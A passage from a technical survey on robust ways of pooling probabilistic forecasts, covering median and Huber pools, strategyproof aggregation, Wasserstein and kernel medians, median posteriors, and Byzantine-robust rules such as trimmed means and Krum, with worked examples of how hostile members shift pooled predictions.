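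The median also leaves out disagreement between members. Three members that predict means of 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, produce a median pool with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The linear pool's standard deviation is 4.2. If the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the outcome, the median pool is far too narrow, but if the members are already calibrated, the linear pool tends to be too wide.

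Epidemic forecasts give some evidence on which problem matters more. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* compares the quantile median and quantile mean with two linear pools. The quantile median had the lowest average absolute error and the best weighted interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. Its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. The linear pools came second, and their intervals contained the outcome too often. The quantile mean had by far the largest errors.

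Organisers of forecasting projects have chosen the median for its robustness. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the team pooling the forecasts made the quantile median its main method before the study began, because they expected occasional bad forecasts, for example from technical errors. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble was a simple average during Taylor and Taylor's study, but it was the median at each quantile level for the forecasts that *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates.

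The US forecasts also show a disadvantage of the median. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), robust methods such as the median limited the effect of extreme forecasts in equally weighted pools, including some forecasts of deaths in Ohio in February 2021. But the median's quantiles were generally lower than the mean's, probably because a few members predicting a surge raise a mean but barely affect a median. This made the median less well calibrated for cases, where the pooled forecasts already tended to be too low. The mean and median differed less when members were weighted by past performance. Both were then protected from extreme forecasts by members with poor records, but not from those by members with high weights.

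No median can correct an error that most members share. If three of five members take their data from a hospital system that undercounts deaths, the median lies within or close to the range of those three members' forecasts, just as it moves with the forecasts of three attackers in the table above.

### A compromise between the median and the average

Peter Huber's loss function, a standard tool of robust statistics, treats small and large gaps differently. Up to a cutoff c, the loss is half the square of the gap. Beyond c it grows in a straight line. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, from August 2026, applies this loss to the distance that each piece of probability has to move. For predictions of a single number, the pooled quantile q at level t solves

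clip(q − Q₁(t)) + … + clip(q − Qₙ(t)) = 0

where clip replaces any number above c with c and any number below −c with −c. With a very large c, nothing is clipped and the result is the quantile average. As c approaches zero, only the signs of the gaps matter and the result approaches the median. A computer can solve the equation at each level by repeatedly halving the interval that contains q.

In the running example, each sound member's quantile pulls the pool in proportion to its gap, but the attacker's pull cannot exceed c. The pooled mean is 1.18 with c = 0.5, 1.3 with c = 1, and 2.3 with c = 5. Moving the attacker from 11 to 1,000 does not change any of these results. If all five members were sound and had means within 0.5 of the average, a cutoff of 0.5 would give exactly the average.

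Unlike the median, the Huber pool can fall outside the sound members' range. At c = 1, its mean is 1.3, which is higher than every sound member's. If f of n equally weighted members are compromised and f is less than n/2, the equation keeps a pooled quantile within fc/(n − f) of that range, or c/4 for one attacker among five. The damage below the breakdown point therefore depends on both c and how much the sound members disagree.

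#### Influence and efficiency

The influence function measures how sensitive a pool is to a small amount of contamination. Take a very large pool, replace a tiny share of it with members that all report one chosen distribution, and divide the change in the pooled quantile by that share. For the Huber pool, the result is

influence(t) = clip(Q_new(t) − Q(t)) / a(t)

Q_new is the contaminating members' quantile function, Q is the pool's, and a(t) is the share of members whose quantiles at level t lie within c of Q(t). The contaminating members' influence on Q(t) is at most c/a(t) in either direction. With quantile averaging, their influence is Q_new(t) − Q(t), which has no limit.

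A lower limit on influence costs efficiency. Suppose the members all report the same shape, and their locations vary normally around the right one with standard deviation σ. Efficiency is the variance of the average's error divided by the variance of the pool's error, so at 50 per cent the pool would need twice as many members to be as accurate as the average. The formulas give these values:

| Cutoff c | Efficiency | Largest shift from 1 per cent contamination |
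|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (median) | 64% | 0.0125σ |
| 0.5σ | 79% | 0.0131σ |
| σ | 90% | 0.0146σ |
| 1.345σ | 95% | 0.0164σ |
| 2σ | 99% | 0.0210σ |
| No cutoff (average) | 100% | no limit |

The traditional cutoff of 1.345σ recovers most of the efficiency that the median loses and raises the largest possible shift by less than a third. These figures apply to a large pool with slight contamination. In a pool of five that includes an attacker, the median is often safer, and σ is hard to estimate when some reports are false.

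One way to choose the cutoff c is to test several values on held-out data. The paper did this with passenger numbers from London Underground stations, treating each station's traffic over the day as a distribution. Twelve stations with a morning peak were the sound members, and five with an evening peak were the contamination. The best cutoff was small, which put the pool close to the median. On other morning-peak stations, the average W2 distance was 0.0526 for the quantile average, 0.0518 for the Huber pool and 0.0522 for the median. The differences are small partly because the morning-peak stations differ from one another, which adds to every method's score. Choosing c this way required a set of stations known to be clean. In another experiment, the researchers had only contaminated data, so they scored each cutoff after dropping the 15 per cent of held-out distributions farthest from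 the pool.

#### Clipping part of a distribution

An earlier method applies Huber's loss to the W2 distance between whole distributions, so each member gets one weight for all its quantiles. The newer method clips each quantile separately. The two methods give the same result if the members differ only in location, but different results when only part of a member's distribution is wrong.

Suppose 30 per cent of the members report distributions with sensible lower halves but wildly wrong upper halves. The older method reduces the weight of their whole distributions, and when the upper halves are extreme enough, it estimates the lower half from only the other 70 per cent of members. The newer method still uses all members for the lower half, which is an advantage when a model has failed only in its upper tail. If a member is compromised, its plausible lower half may be false too, and reducing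 the weight of its whole distribution can be better.

### Members who want to sway the result

An adviser who exaggerates to make the pool match their own view is a more ordinary problem than an attacker who wants to push it away from the truth. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies. Paying advisers according to a proper score would encourage honesty, but it is impractical if the outcome is decades away.

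Suppose five members give probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that a river will stay below a flood barrier. The member who reports 0.6 wants the pooled probability to be as close to 0.6 as possible. The average is 0.4, and the member could raise it to 0.48 by reporting 1 instead. The median is also 0.4, but a higher report would not change it and a report below 0.4 would lower it, so the member can do no better than to report honestly.

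Laraki and Varloot call a pooling rule level-strategyproof if no member can bring the pooled cumulative probability at any threshold closer to its own by misreporting. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy whichever threshold the decision uses. It also minimizes the area between the pool's CDF and the member's own, and the same holds if the gaps between them are squared or raised to any other positive power.

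When the number of members is even, the rule has to choose one of the two middle values instead of averaging them. If four members report 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, averaging the middle values gives 0.5. The member who believes 0.6 can report 0.8 instead and move the result to exactly 0.6. Always taking the lower of the two middle values, or always the upper, removes this incentive to misreport.

#### Strategyproof rules that one attacker can break

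The median is one of a family of level-strategyproof rules. Laraki and Varloot prove that every such rule that treats the n members alike takes the median of their cumulative probabilities and n + 1 values that the designer fixes in advance for each threshold. They then add two requirements. If all the members give an event probability 0, or all give it probability 1, the pool must do the same, and if they all give an interval positive probability, the pool must too. The only rules that meet both requirements are those that sort the members' cumulative probabilities at each threshold and always take the one in the same position, such as the lowest or the third lowest.

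These rules are all strategyproof, but some are more robust than others. If outcomes are ordered from safe to dangerous, taking the lowest cumulative probability at each threshold means following the member that predicts the most danger there. That member has no reason to exaggerate if its only goal is for the pool to match its own prediction. But in the running example, an attacker that reports a mean of 11 makes the pooled mean 11. With five members, only the median, which is the third lowest value, withstands two attackers.

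Laraki and Varloot consider the median's lack of diversity its main drawback. If two members are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another, the median gives the third member's outcome no probability. Their alternative takes the median of the n members' cumulative probabilities and the fixed values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. In this example, it gives the two outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, as the linear pool would. It is still level-strategyproof, but it gives an attacker a fixed share of the probability. In the running example, each fifth of the pooled distribution comes from a different member, in order from the lowest mean to the highest. The top fifth comes from the attacker and lies above 11.8, so the pooled mean is 3.04, as with the plain averages, and the attacker can raise it without limit.

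A member who cares about a range instead of a threshold can still gain by lying, like the attacker who emptied the interval from 1.0 to 1.1. Laraki and Varloot prove that this problem has no general solution. If a level-strategyproof rule also makes the pooled probability of every event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, it must always copy the same member.

Distances between CDFs also assume that the outcomes have a natural order. This is an advantage for an earthquake scale, because a forecast of magnitude 1 is then closer to a forecast of magnitude 2 than to a forecast of magnitude 9. Other members may care only about how far the pooled probability of each outcome is from their own, regardless of order. With four or more outcomes, any rule that preserves unanimous certainty and makes honesty the best strategy for both kinds of member must always follow the same member.

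## Medians for predictions of several quantities

A median is easy to find when values can be sorted, but joint predictions of several quantities have no natural order. Applying the one-dimensional formulas to them can give impossible results. Suppose three models predict whether each of two towns will flood, with 1 for a flood and 0 for none. One model is certain that neither town will flood, another that only the first will, and the third that only the second will. Each model's joint CDF gives the probability that the first number is at most x and the second is at most y. Taking the median of the three CDFs at every point assigns a probability of 1 to a flood in the first town alone, 1 to a flood in the second alone, and −1 to floods in both.

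Taking a separate median for each quantity avoids negative probabilities, but it leaves out how the quantities vary together. It can also contradict a prediction that all the models share. Suppose three models each predict 30 mm of rain over a region, all of it falling in one of three valleys, and each model predicts a different valley. The median for each valley is zero, so the pool predicts no rain.

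### Replacing order with distance

The Fréchet median needs only a distance d between distributions. It is the distribution M that minimises

w₁d(P₁, M) + … + wₙd(Pₙ, M)

where P₁ to Pₙ are the members' joint distributions. If d is W1, this is the Wasserstein median. In the rainfall example it predicts 10 mm in each valley, which keeps the total at 30 mm. Carlier and colleagues prove that one can construct any W1 median by drawing one outcome from each member, with the draws suitably coordinated, and then choosing a geometric median of those draws. A geometric median of a set of points always lies within the smallest convex region containing them. So if every member's predictions satisfy a convex constraint, such as a fixed total, the W1 median satisfies it too.

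The median can still be implausible. Carlier and colleagues give an example in which four members each spread their probability evenly over a thin strip. The strips lie to the north, south, east and west of a central point and all point towards it. Every W1 median puts all its probability in a small square at the centre, where no member puts any. If each strip is 1 km long and 0.1 km wide, the members' densities are 10 per square kilometre, while the median's must reach at least 100. If the members were predicting a ship's position and the central square were part of an island, the median would put the ship on land. For a single quantity, the vertical selection avoids this problem.

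### How far a minority can move the median

Carlier and colleagues prove that the breakdown point of the W1 median is the weight of the lightest group of members that together hold at least half the total weight. With five equally weighted members, it is three fifths, as for the median of five numbers. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.6, because no single member holds half the weight and the lightest pair holds 0.6.

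The triangle inequality is enough to show why a smaller group cannot move the median arbitrarily far. Let M be the median of the clean reports, and let C be the largest distance from M to any member. An attacker then corrupts members with total weight d, and the median moves a distance D to M′. Each sound member is at most C from M and at least D − C from M′, so the move takes the median at least D − 2C farther from it. The move can bring the median closer to a corrupted member by at most D. Because M′ minimises the weighted sum of distances, the loss cannot exceed the gain:

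(1 − d)(D − 2C) ≤ dD

If d is less than one half, this gives

D ≤ 2C(1 − d)/(1 − 2d) = 2C + 2Cd/(1 − 2d)

The last expression is the bound in Carlier and colleagues' proof, where d is the largest total weight below one half that a group of members can have. The proof gives 1 − 2d in the denominator, although one line of the paper has 1 − d. With five equally weighted members, the bound is 2.7C if one is corrupted and 6C if two are. If corrupted members hold at least half the weight, they can make a distant distribution a median by all reporting it.

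The drifting-buoy example shows how loose the bound can be. This time, one of the five predictions is centred on a point and the other four are centred 10 km north, south, east and west of it, so C is 10 km. An attacker then replaces the central prediction, the northern one and the southern one in turn with predictions centred 300 km east and 200 km south. When all the members report the same shape, placing that shape at the geometric median of their centres gives a W1 median:

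| Attackers among five | Shift of the W2 barycenter | Shift of the W1 median | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 km | 4.6 km | 27 km |
| 2 | 145 km | 11 km | 60 km |
| 3 | 216 km | 361 km | none |

With two attackers, the median's centre lies outside the triangle formed by the three sound centres, whereas the median for a single quantity always stays within the sound members' range.

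Members can also gain by misreporting under the geometric median. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues cite a result that, for any factor k, one member can in some cases bring the geometric median k times closer to its true opinion by misreporting. The geometric median therefore also lacks the level-strategyproof property of one-dimensional medians.

As with numbers, no rule whose output shifts along with the reports can have a breakdown point much above one half. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues prove this for any metric space in which reports can shift arbitrarily far without changing the distances between them.

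### Choosing the distance

The proof above uses only the triangle inequality, so the bound holds for any distance. But the choice of distance determines how hard the median is to find and which features of the prediction it protects.

The sum of W1 distances to the members' distributions is convex under mixing, so a search that keeps reducing it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't a median. There may be several medians, though. If the pool has just two members, with equal weights and different distributions, every mixture of the two is a median.

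W2 lacks this convexity. Start with all the probability at 0 and move a share t of it to 1. The W1 distance from the starting point is t, but the W2 distance is √t. At t = 0.5, the W2 distance is 0.71, which is more than 0.5, the average of its values at the two ends, so it is not convex. Averaging quantiles instead of probabilities restores convexity for a single quantity, but this method is not available for several. An algorithm may therefore stop at a local minimum, and the breakdown guarantee covers only the true W2 median.

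Kernel distances use a measure of similarity between two outcomes, such as k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls as x and y move apart. The squared distance between P and Q is the average similarity of two independent draws from P, plus the same average for Q, minus twice the average similarity of a draw from P and an independent draw from Q. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if P and Q are identical.

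Kernel distances obey the rules of Euclidean geometry, although usually in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The median is therefore unique unless all the members lie on one line in that space. The bound is also tighter. At the median, the members' pulls, each with a strength equal to its weight, have to balance. When the median is far from the sound members, they all pull in nearly the same direction, and the attackers do not have enough weight to resist. This gives

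D ≤ C(1 − d)/√(1 − 2d)

For two corrupted members among five, the limit is 1.34C instead of 6C, with D and C both measured in the kernel distance.

A kernel median is a linear pool whose weights depend on how far each member is from the result. In the buoy example with one attacker and h = 14 km, the attacker's weight falls from 20 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and each of the four sound members has 22.8 per cent. Similarity is almost zero at 300 km, so reporting a more distant position would not lower the attacker's weight further. The pooled mean is 32 km from the centre of the sound predictions, and it would be 318 km away if the attacker reported a position ten times as far out. A kernel median therefore keeps most of the probability near the sound predictions but does not limit how far an attacker can move the mean. The W1 median does limit this, because the distance between two distributions'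 means cannot exceed their W1 distance.

| Distance | Convex under mixing | Unique median | Main cost | Does a minority's influence on the mean have a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | yes | often not | moving probability across a grid of outcomes | yes |
| W2 | no | not guaranteed | repeated transport problems, with possible local minima | yes, for the true median |
| Kernel, with bounded similarity | yes | yes, unless the members lie on one line | comparing every pair of draws | no |

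### Computing the median

Weiszfeld's algorithm finds geometric medians by repeated averaging. In each round, it divides each member's weight by its distance from the current guess, rescales the results to sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average, which becomes the next guess. In the buoy example with one attacker, the ordinary average is 72 km from the centre of the sound predictions. Starting from that average, the guess is 22 km away after one round and 7.6 km after two, and it eventually settles at 4.6 km. If a guess coincides with a member, the formula divides by zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the distances.

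The same steps work for kernel medians, with members' distributions in place of points, and only the mixture weights change from round to round. Most of the computation goes into the similarities between members. Computing the similarity of two members with 1,000 draws each takes a million comparisons, but the algorithm can reuse the result in every round.

W1 medians generally need a different approach. If the outcomes lie on a grid, finding the median is a linear program. The unknowns are how much of each member's probability to move from each cell to every other cell, and how much to leave in place. These amounts must account for all of each member's probability and give every member the same final distribution. The median is the shared distribution that minimises the weighted average distance moved. A 28 by 28 grid already has about 615,000 unknowns per member.

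Sinkhorn's algorithm adds the same kind of penalty as entropic barycenters, so it can use simple repeated rescaling instead of solving a linear program. Carlier and colleagues describe it as the most popular approach but warn that it can blur the results, become numerically unstable and use a lot of memory. On a grid of 420 by 420 cells, a full table of distances between cells has 31 billion entries and would take about 250 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry.

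They avoid this table by recording how much probability flows through each cell, and in which direction, instead of where each unit starts and ends. On a flat map this takes only two numbers per cell for each member. The cheapest flow from one distribution to another has a total size equal to their W1 distance, so the median is the destination that minimises the weighted total flow. The researchers find it with the Douglas–Rachford method, which repeats two operations:

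1. Shorten every flow arrow by a fixed amount, removing those that are already shorter, and adjust the candidate median so that its probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. Make the smallest change to the flows and the candidate that ensures every flow carries its member's distribution exactly to the candidate.

The second operation requires solving large systems of equations, but each equation involves only neighbouring cells. The method extrapolates between the two operations and converges from any starting point. Carlier and colleagues ran it on a grid of 420 by 420 cells on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and after 2,000 rounds the result changed very little between rounds. A competing method, primal-dual hybrid gradient, was always very slow in their tests.

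A small change between rounds does not by itself show that the result is close to a median, but duality provides an independent check. The check uses one function of the outcome for each member, chosen so that no function changes by more than 1 per unit of distance and the functions' weighted sum is never positive. Each function is averaged over its member's distribution, and the weighted sum of these averages is a lower bound on the total distance. A candidate whose total distance is close to this bound is nearly optimal.

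### Medians of posteriors from split data

Splitting data among members can confine a poisoned example to one of them, as with classifiers. Bayesian statisticians use the same idea to estimate unknown parameters. A posterior is the distribution over the parameters implied by the data and prior knowledge. Minsker and co-authors divide the data into m disjoint subsets, compute a posterior on each and take the median of the m posteriors, which Bonnet-Weill and colleagues describe as an early use of medians of probability measures.

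A posterior based on only part of the data is too wide, so the method first raises each subset's likelihood to the power m, as if the subset appeared m times. For example, when estimating a mean from 900 observations with a standard deviation of 1 and no useful prior knowledge, the full posterior has a standard deviation of 0.033. With nine subsets of 100, each subset posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, which the correction reduces to 0.033.

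If no data were corrupted, the logarithmic pool would be the ideal way to combine the corrected posteriors. Multiplying them and taking the m-th root gives the prior times the likelihood of all the data, which is the full posterior after rescaling. But the full posterior has no protection against bad records. If one of the 900 observations is too high by 9,000, the full posterior moves by 10. The same error moves one subset posterior by 90 and does not affect the other eight, so the median of the nine barely changes.

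This protection makes the median posterior less accurate when the data are clean. The corrected subset posteriors have the right width, but their centres still vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The median of nine such centres has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.041, compared with 0.033 for the full posterior. The median posterior is only as wide as the full posterior, so its 95 per cent intervals contain the true value only about 89 per cent of the time.

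The guarantee comes from the same argument as the breakdown bound, with the truth in place of the clean median. If a share d of the subset posteriors fails, and the rest lie within r of a distribution concentrated on the true parameters, the median lies within 2r(1 − d)/(1 − 2d) of that distribution. With four failures among nine, this bound is 10r for W1, while the kernel bound is 1.67r. If an attacker has corrupted two of the nine subsets, and each of the other seven has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of more than four failures in total is about 0.4 per cent.

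As with classifiers, using more subsets leaves less data in each, so r grows. Where the bad records fall matters more than how many there are. With nine subsets, any four bad records are tolerable, but five could contaminate a majority of the subsets if each fell in a different one. If 1 per cent of all records are bad and are scattered at random, a subset of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, so a majority of the nine would usually be contaminated. With 90 subsets of ten, only about 10 per cent of the subsets would be contaminated.

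Computing exact posteriors is often too slow, so variational Bayes looks for the best approximation within a convenient family, such as normal distributions. The full posterior minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the corrected subset posteriors. A min-max median replaces this average. For each candidate approximation and rival, it subtracts the rival's divergence from the candidate's on every subset and takes the median of these differences. It then chooses the candidate whose largest median against any rival is smallest. Comparing candidates in pairs cancels each posterior's unknown normalising constant. A few corrupted subsets can't dominate the comparison, since each contributes only one of the differences.

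### Clipping movement in several dimensions

*Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* also extends the Huber pool to joint predictions. At the solution, every member pulls each piece of the pooled distribution toward its matching piece, with a strength of at most the cutoff c. The problem remains convex under mixing, whereas the older method, which clips whole W2 distances, can have several local minima when there is more than one quantity.

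With n equally weighted members, the breakdown point is (n + 1)/(2n) if n is odd, which is 3/5 for five members. If n is even, it lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/n. The paper also covers members whose distributions are known only through samples. As the number of members and the samples from each both increase, the computed result approaches the Huber barycenter of the population the members come from, if that barycenter is unique.

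Clipping can change which pieces of probability the best plan matches, although on a line it never has to. Suppose one distribution puts half its probability at (0, 0) and half at about (−0.08, 1.00), and another puts half at (1, 0) and half at (0, 0). The best plan under squared distance moves both halves by exactly 1. Under Huber's loss with c = 1, the best plan leaves the half at (0, 0) in place and moves the other half by 1.47, because this loss penalizes a single long move relatively less than squared distance does.

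The researchers tried the method on nine handwritten digits, treating the ink in each picture as a distribution over 28 by 28 pixels. Six pictures showed a 1 and three showed a 0. The W2 barycenter kept traces of the zeros' loops, while the W1 median was closer to the vertical stroke of the ones. Lowering the cutoff c from 0.48 to 0.03 of the picture's width moved the result gradually from the barycenter towards the median. This shows that the method interpolates as intended, but a single set of nine pictures chosen for their contrast is weak evidence about which cutoff would suit real predictions.

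### Making influence proportional to weight

Even with a breakdown point near one half, a large minority can do considerable damage, and there is no protection against a majority. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues study a stricter property called Lipschitz resilience, which Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Villemaud introduced. Under this property, members with total weight w can move the result by at most a constant times w, even if they form a majority.

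A median gains this property if one adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed point called the anchor. For points x₁ to xₙ and an anchor a, the quadratically regularized geometric median minimises

|y − a|²/L + w₁|y − x₁| + … + wₙ|y − xₙ|

Changing reports with total weight w can change the members' combined pull on y by at most 2w. The penalty's pull changes by 2/L for each unit that y moves, so the result can move by at most Lw. With L = 100 km in the buoy example, one attacker among five can move the result by at most 20 km. Three can move it by at most 60 km, whereas they moved the ordinary median by 361 km.

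The result also lies within L/2 of the anchor, whatever the members report. If the anchor is the buoy's last known position and the buoy has since drifted 200 km, the result will be at least 150 km from the buoy's true position even if all five members are right. A larger L reduces this risk but gives attackers more influence. Limits on the members also don't restrict the influence of whoever chooses the anchor. In Bayesian terms, the anchor is the centre of a normal prior, and a larger L means less confidence in it. Tournesol, a platform that recommends content based on users' judgements, uses Lipschitz resilience.

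Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend the method to distributions in two ways. The first adds a quadratic penalty to the W1 median. They prove that the attackers' influence on this version is at most a constant times a power of the attackers' weight, a weaker property that they call Hölder resilience. If the power were one half, for instance, reducing the attackers' weight from 4 to 1 per cent would only halve the limit. The second represents the members by the same maps that linearized barycenters use. These maps behave like points in ordinary space, so this version is Lipschitz resilient.

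Repeating the linearized version, with each result as the next anchor and reference, approximates the W2 median. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues prove that if any subsequence of the results converges, its limit is a critical point of the W2 problem, where small changes give no first-order improvement. That point may be only a local minimum. Moving the anchor also weakens the original guarantee, because each round limits movement only from the latest anchor.

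### When every member is slightly corrupted

The guarantees above depend on how many members are corrupted, and a member counts as corrupted even if an attacker has replaced only one of its draws. Suppose five members each supply 1,000 draws. If an attacker replaces every draw from two members, 40 per cent of all draws are corrupted, but the W1 median can move only a limited distance. The breakdown theorem gives no such limit if the attacker instead replaces ten draws in every member, because all five members are then corrupted, even though only 1 per cent of the draws are.

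This gap matters in practice because a bug in shared simulation software, or a poisoned data source that every member uses, could corrupt all the members in the same way. Suppose the five members agree on the buoy's position, and an attacker moves the same 1 per cent of probability in each of them to a point 10,000 km away. The corrupted reports are identical, so their W1 median is also that report, and its mean is 100 km off. The Huber barycenter gives the same result, because it only clips disagreement between members and here there is none.

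In this example, the attacker can change the probability of any event by at most 0.01. They can change a kernel distance with a maximum similarity of 1 by at most 0.014, however far they move the probability mass. As with the linear pool, decisions based on common events are therefore much safer than those based on a mean or an extreme quantile.

Protecting the mean requires robustness within each member as well as between members. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* reviews several methods that change the transport problem. Some discard a set amount of probability before measuring distance, and others relax the requirement to match each distribution exactly. Cheng and Liu's robust barycenter instead caps the distance any piece of probability can contribute. All of these methods can suppress a real but unlikely outcome. If the sound members correctly give a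 distant position a 1 per cent chance, a rule that discards 1 per cent of each distribution may remove it.

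## Pooling class probabilities when some members are hostile

Class probabilities are bounded, so the most extreme report an attacker can send assigns all the probability to a single class. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues note that the breakdown point does not measure manipulation within such bounds. It is therefore more useful to ask how far attackers can shift each class's probability, and whether they can change which class ranks first.

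Suppose five classifiers each classify a picture as a cat, a dog or a fox. Three sound members report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.65, 0.2, 0.15), and two hostile members report (0, 1, 0). The average of the sound members is (0.65, 0.23, 0.12), which puts cat ahead by 0.42. The average of all five is (0.39, 0.54, 0.07), so the pooled prediction is dog.

If f attackers among n members all give the runner-up a probability of 1, they overturn the mean's choice whenever the sound members' average lead is smaller than f/(n − f). Two attackers among five members can overturn any lead below 0.67. With one attacker and the same three sound members, the limit would be 0.33 and cat would still win.

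The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each class separately. Here it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which makes cat the top class. Each median stays within the range of the sound members' values for that class, so cat gets at least 0.6 and dog at most 0.3 whatever the two attackers report.

These medians happen to sum to 1, but medians usually need rescaling. If the attackers favored fox instead, the medians would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15, which sum to 0.95. Rescaling gives (0.63, 0.21, 0.16), and the probability of fox is then slightly higher than any sound member's. If three members are each certain of a different class, every median is zero and rescaling is impossible.

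The median can also overturn a choice shared by all the sound members. Suppose the sound members report (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the two attackers again report (0, 1, 0). All three sound members put cat first, but the median is 0.4 for cat and 0.45 for dog. A majority vote would choose cat by three to two. Voting is therefore safer when sound members agree on the class but differ in confidence, although it discards the probabilities.

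### Averaging scores instead of probabilities

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Averaging the members' logits before applying softmax gives the equally weighted logarithmic pool, in which the attackers' zeros would make the pooled probability of cat zero.

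An attacker can change the logarithmic pool's top class without reporting a zero. If one attacker joins the three sound members and reports (0.04, 0.95, 0.01), the logarithmic pool is (0.454, 0.459, 0.087), so dog ranks first. Under the linear pool, cat would still lead by 0.49 to 0.43 even if the attacker reported (0, 1, 0).

With an odd number of members, the coordinate-wise median is the same over probabilities as over their logarithms, because taking logarithms preserves order. The median over raw logits can differ, because adding 100 to all of one member's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change the median.

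### Rules from Byzantine-robust learning

Most of the rules for pooling vectors from hostile members come from federated learning, in which several clients train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, every client computes a gradient, a vector describing how changing each parameter would change the model's error. The server pools the gradients into a vector F and updates the parameters θ to θ − αF, where α is the step size. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that attackers know the whole system, collaborate and can send any vector. Researchers therefore replace the plain average with robust rules, which also work on vectors of class probabilities.

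The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each class and averages the rest. With five members and f = 2, it equals the median. If the designer expects only one attacker and sets f = 1, the result after rescaling is (0.42, 0.51, 0.07), and the pooled prediction is dog.

The geometric median of the five reports is exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the second sound member's report. At that point, the other four members each pull with strength 1, but their pulls largely cancel, leaving a combined pull of 0.26, which is too weak to move the result. A geometric median of class probabilities always sums to 1, so it needs no rescaling.

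Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, selects the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With five members and f = 2, the sum has only one term, the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. The two hostile reports are identical, so their sums are zero and Krum picks their report, (0, 1, 0).

Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 members, or seven for two attackers. With seven members, each member's score uses the distances to its three nearest neighbours. An attacker has only one accomplice, so at least two of its three neighbours are sound. If two more sound members report (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), no sound member scores above 0.035, while each attacker scores 1.8. A variant called multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring reports, so it discards less of the sound members' information.

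Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and co-authors proposed for clients with dissimilar data, adjusts the reports before another rule pools them. It replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself. In the example, all three sound reports become their own average, (0.65, 0.23, 0.12). Each hostile report becomes (0.2, 0.77, 0.03), the average of the two hostile reports and the nearest sound one. The coordinate-wise median of the five mixed reports is exactly the sound members' average.

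| Rule, with five members and two attackers | Cat | Dog | Fox | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 | dog |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 | dog |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| Geometric median | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| Krum, with too few members | 0 | 1 | 0 | dog |
| Neighbour mixing, then median | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 | cat |

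### Why disagreement sets a floor

Allouah and co-authors also introduced a common way to measure these rules, which Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, apply to predictions. Let m be the average of the sound reports and V their average squared distance from m. A rule is robust with coefficient κ if, whatever the attackers report,

|pool − m|² ≤ κV

For the trimmed mean,

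κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

This coefficient depends only on the compromised share f/n. It is 0.43 for one attacker among 17 members, 3.9 for four among 17, and 36 for two among five. In the cat example, V is 0.0044, so the bound limits the error to 0.40, and the actual error is 0.085.

If the sound members agree exactly, V is zero and the pool must match them. If they disagree, no rule can always avoid error. Suppose five members report the probability of a class, and at most one is compromised. Four report 0 and one reports 1. If the 1 is false, the sound members all report 0, so the rule must return 0. But if the 1 is genuine and one of the zeros is false, the sound average is 0.25, and the rule's answer of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. V is then 0.1875, so κ must be at least 0.0625/0.1875, or one third.

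The same argument shows that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for any n and f. If one member in five is compromised, no rule can guarantee an error below 0.58 times √V, the sound members' typical distance from their average. Adding members does not lower this bound if the share of compromised members stays the same.

### A small error can still change the class

A bound on the distance from the sound average is more useful for gradients than for predictions. A small error in a gradient changes the model's parameters only slightly, and later rounds may correct it. When the pool is used to choose a class, a small error can change the choice, and there may be no later round to correct it. Dhasade and colleagues give an example where the sound average could be (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the robust pool (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). These are only 0.014 apart but lead to different classes.

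Attackers also have different opportunities in the two settings. In training, servers often ask only a random sample of clients for each update, as in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024). If 20 of 100 clients are hostile and the server samples ten per round, attackers make up at least half of the sample in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. For pooled predictions, Dhasade and colleagues allow the hostile members to change with each input, so the server cannot rely on reputations from earlier predictions.

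They prove that the trimmed mean chooses the same class as the mean of all n uncorrupted reports whenever that mean's lead is greater than

2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ

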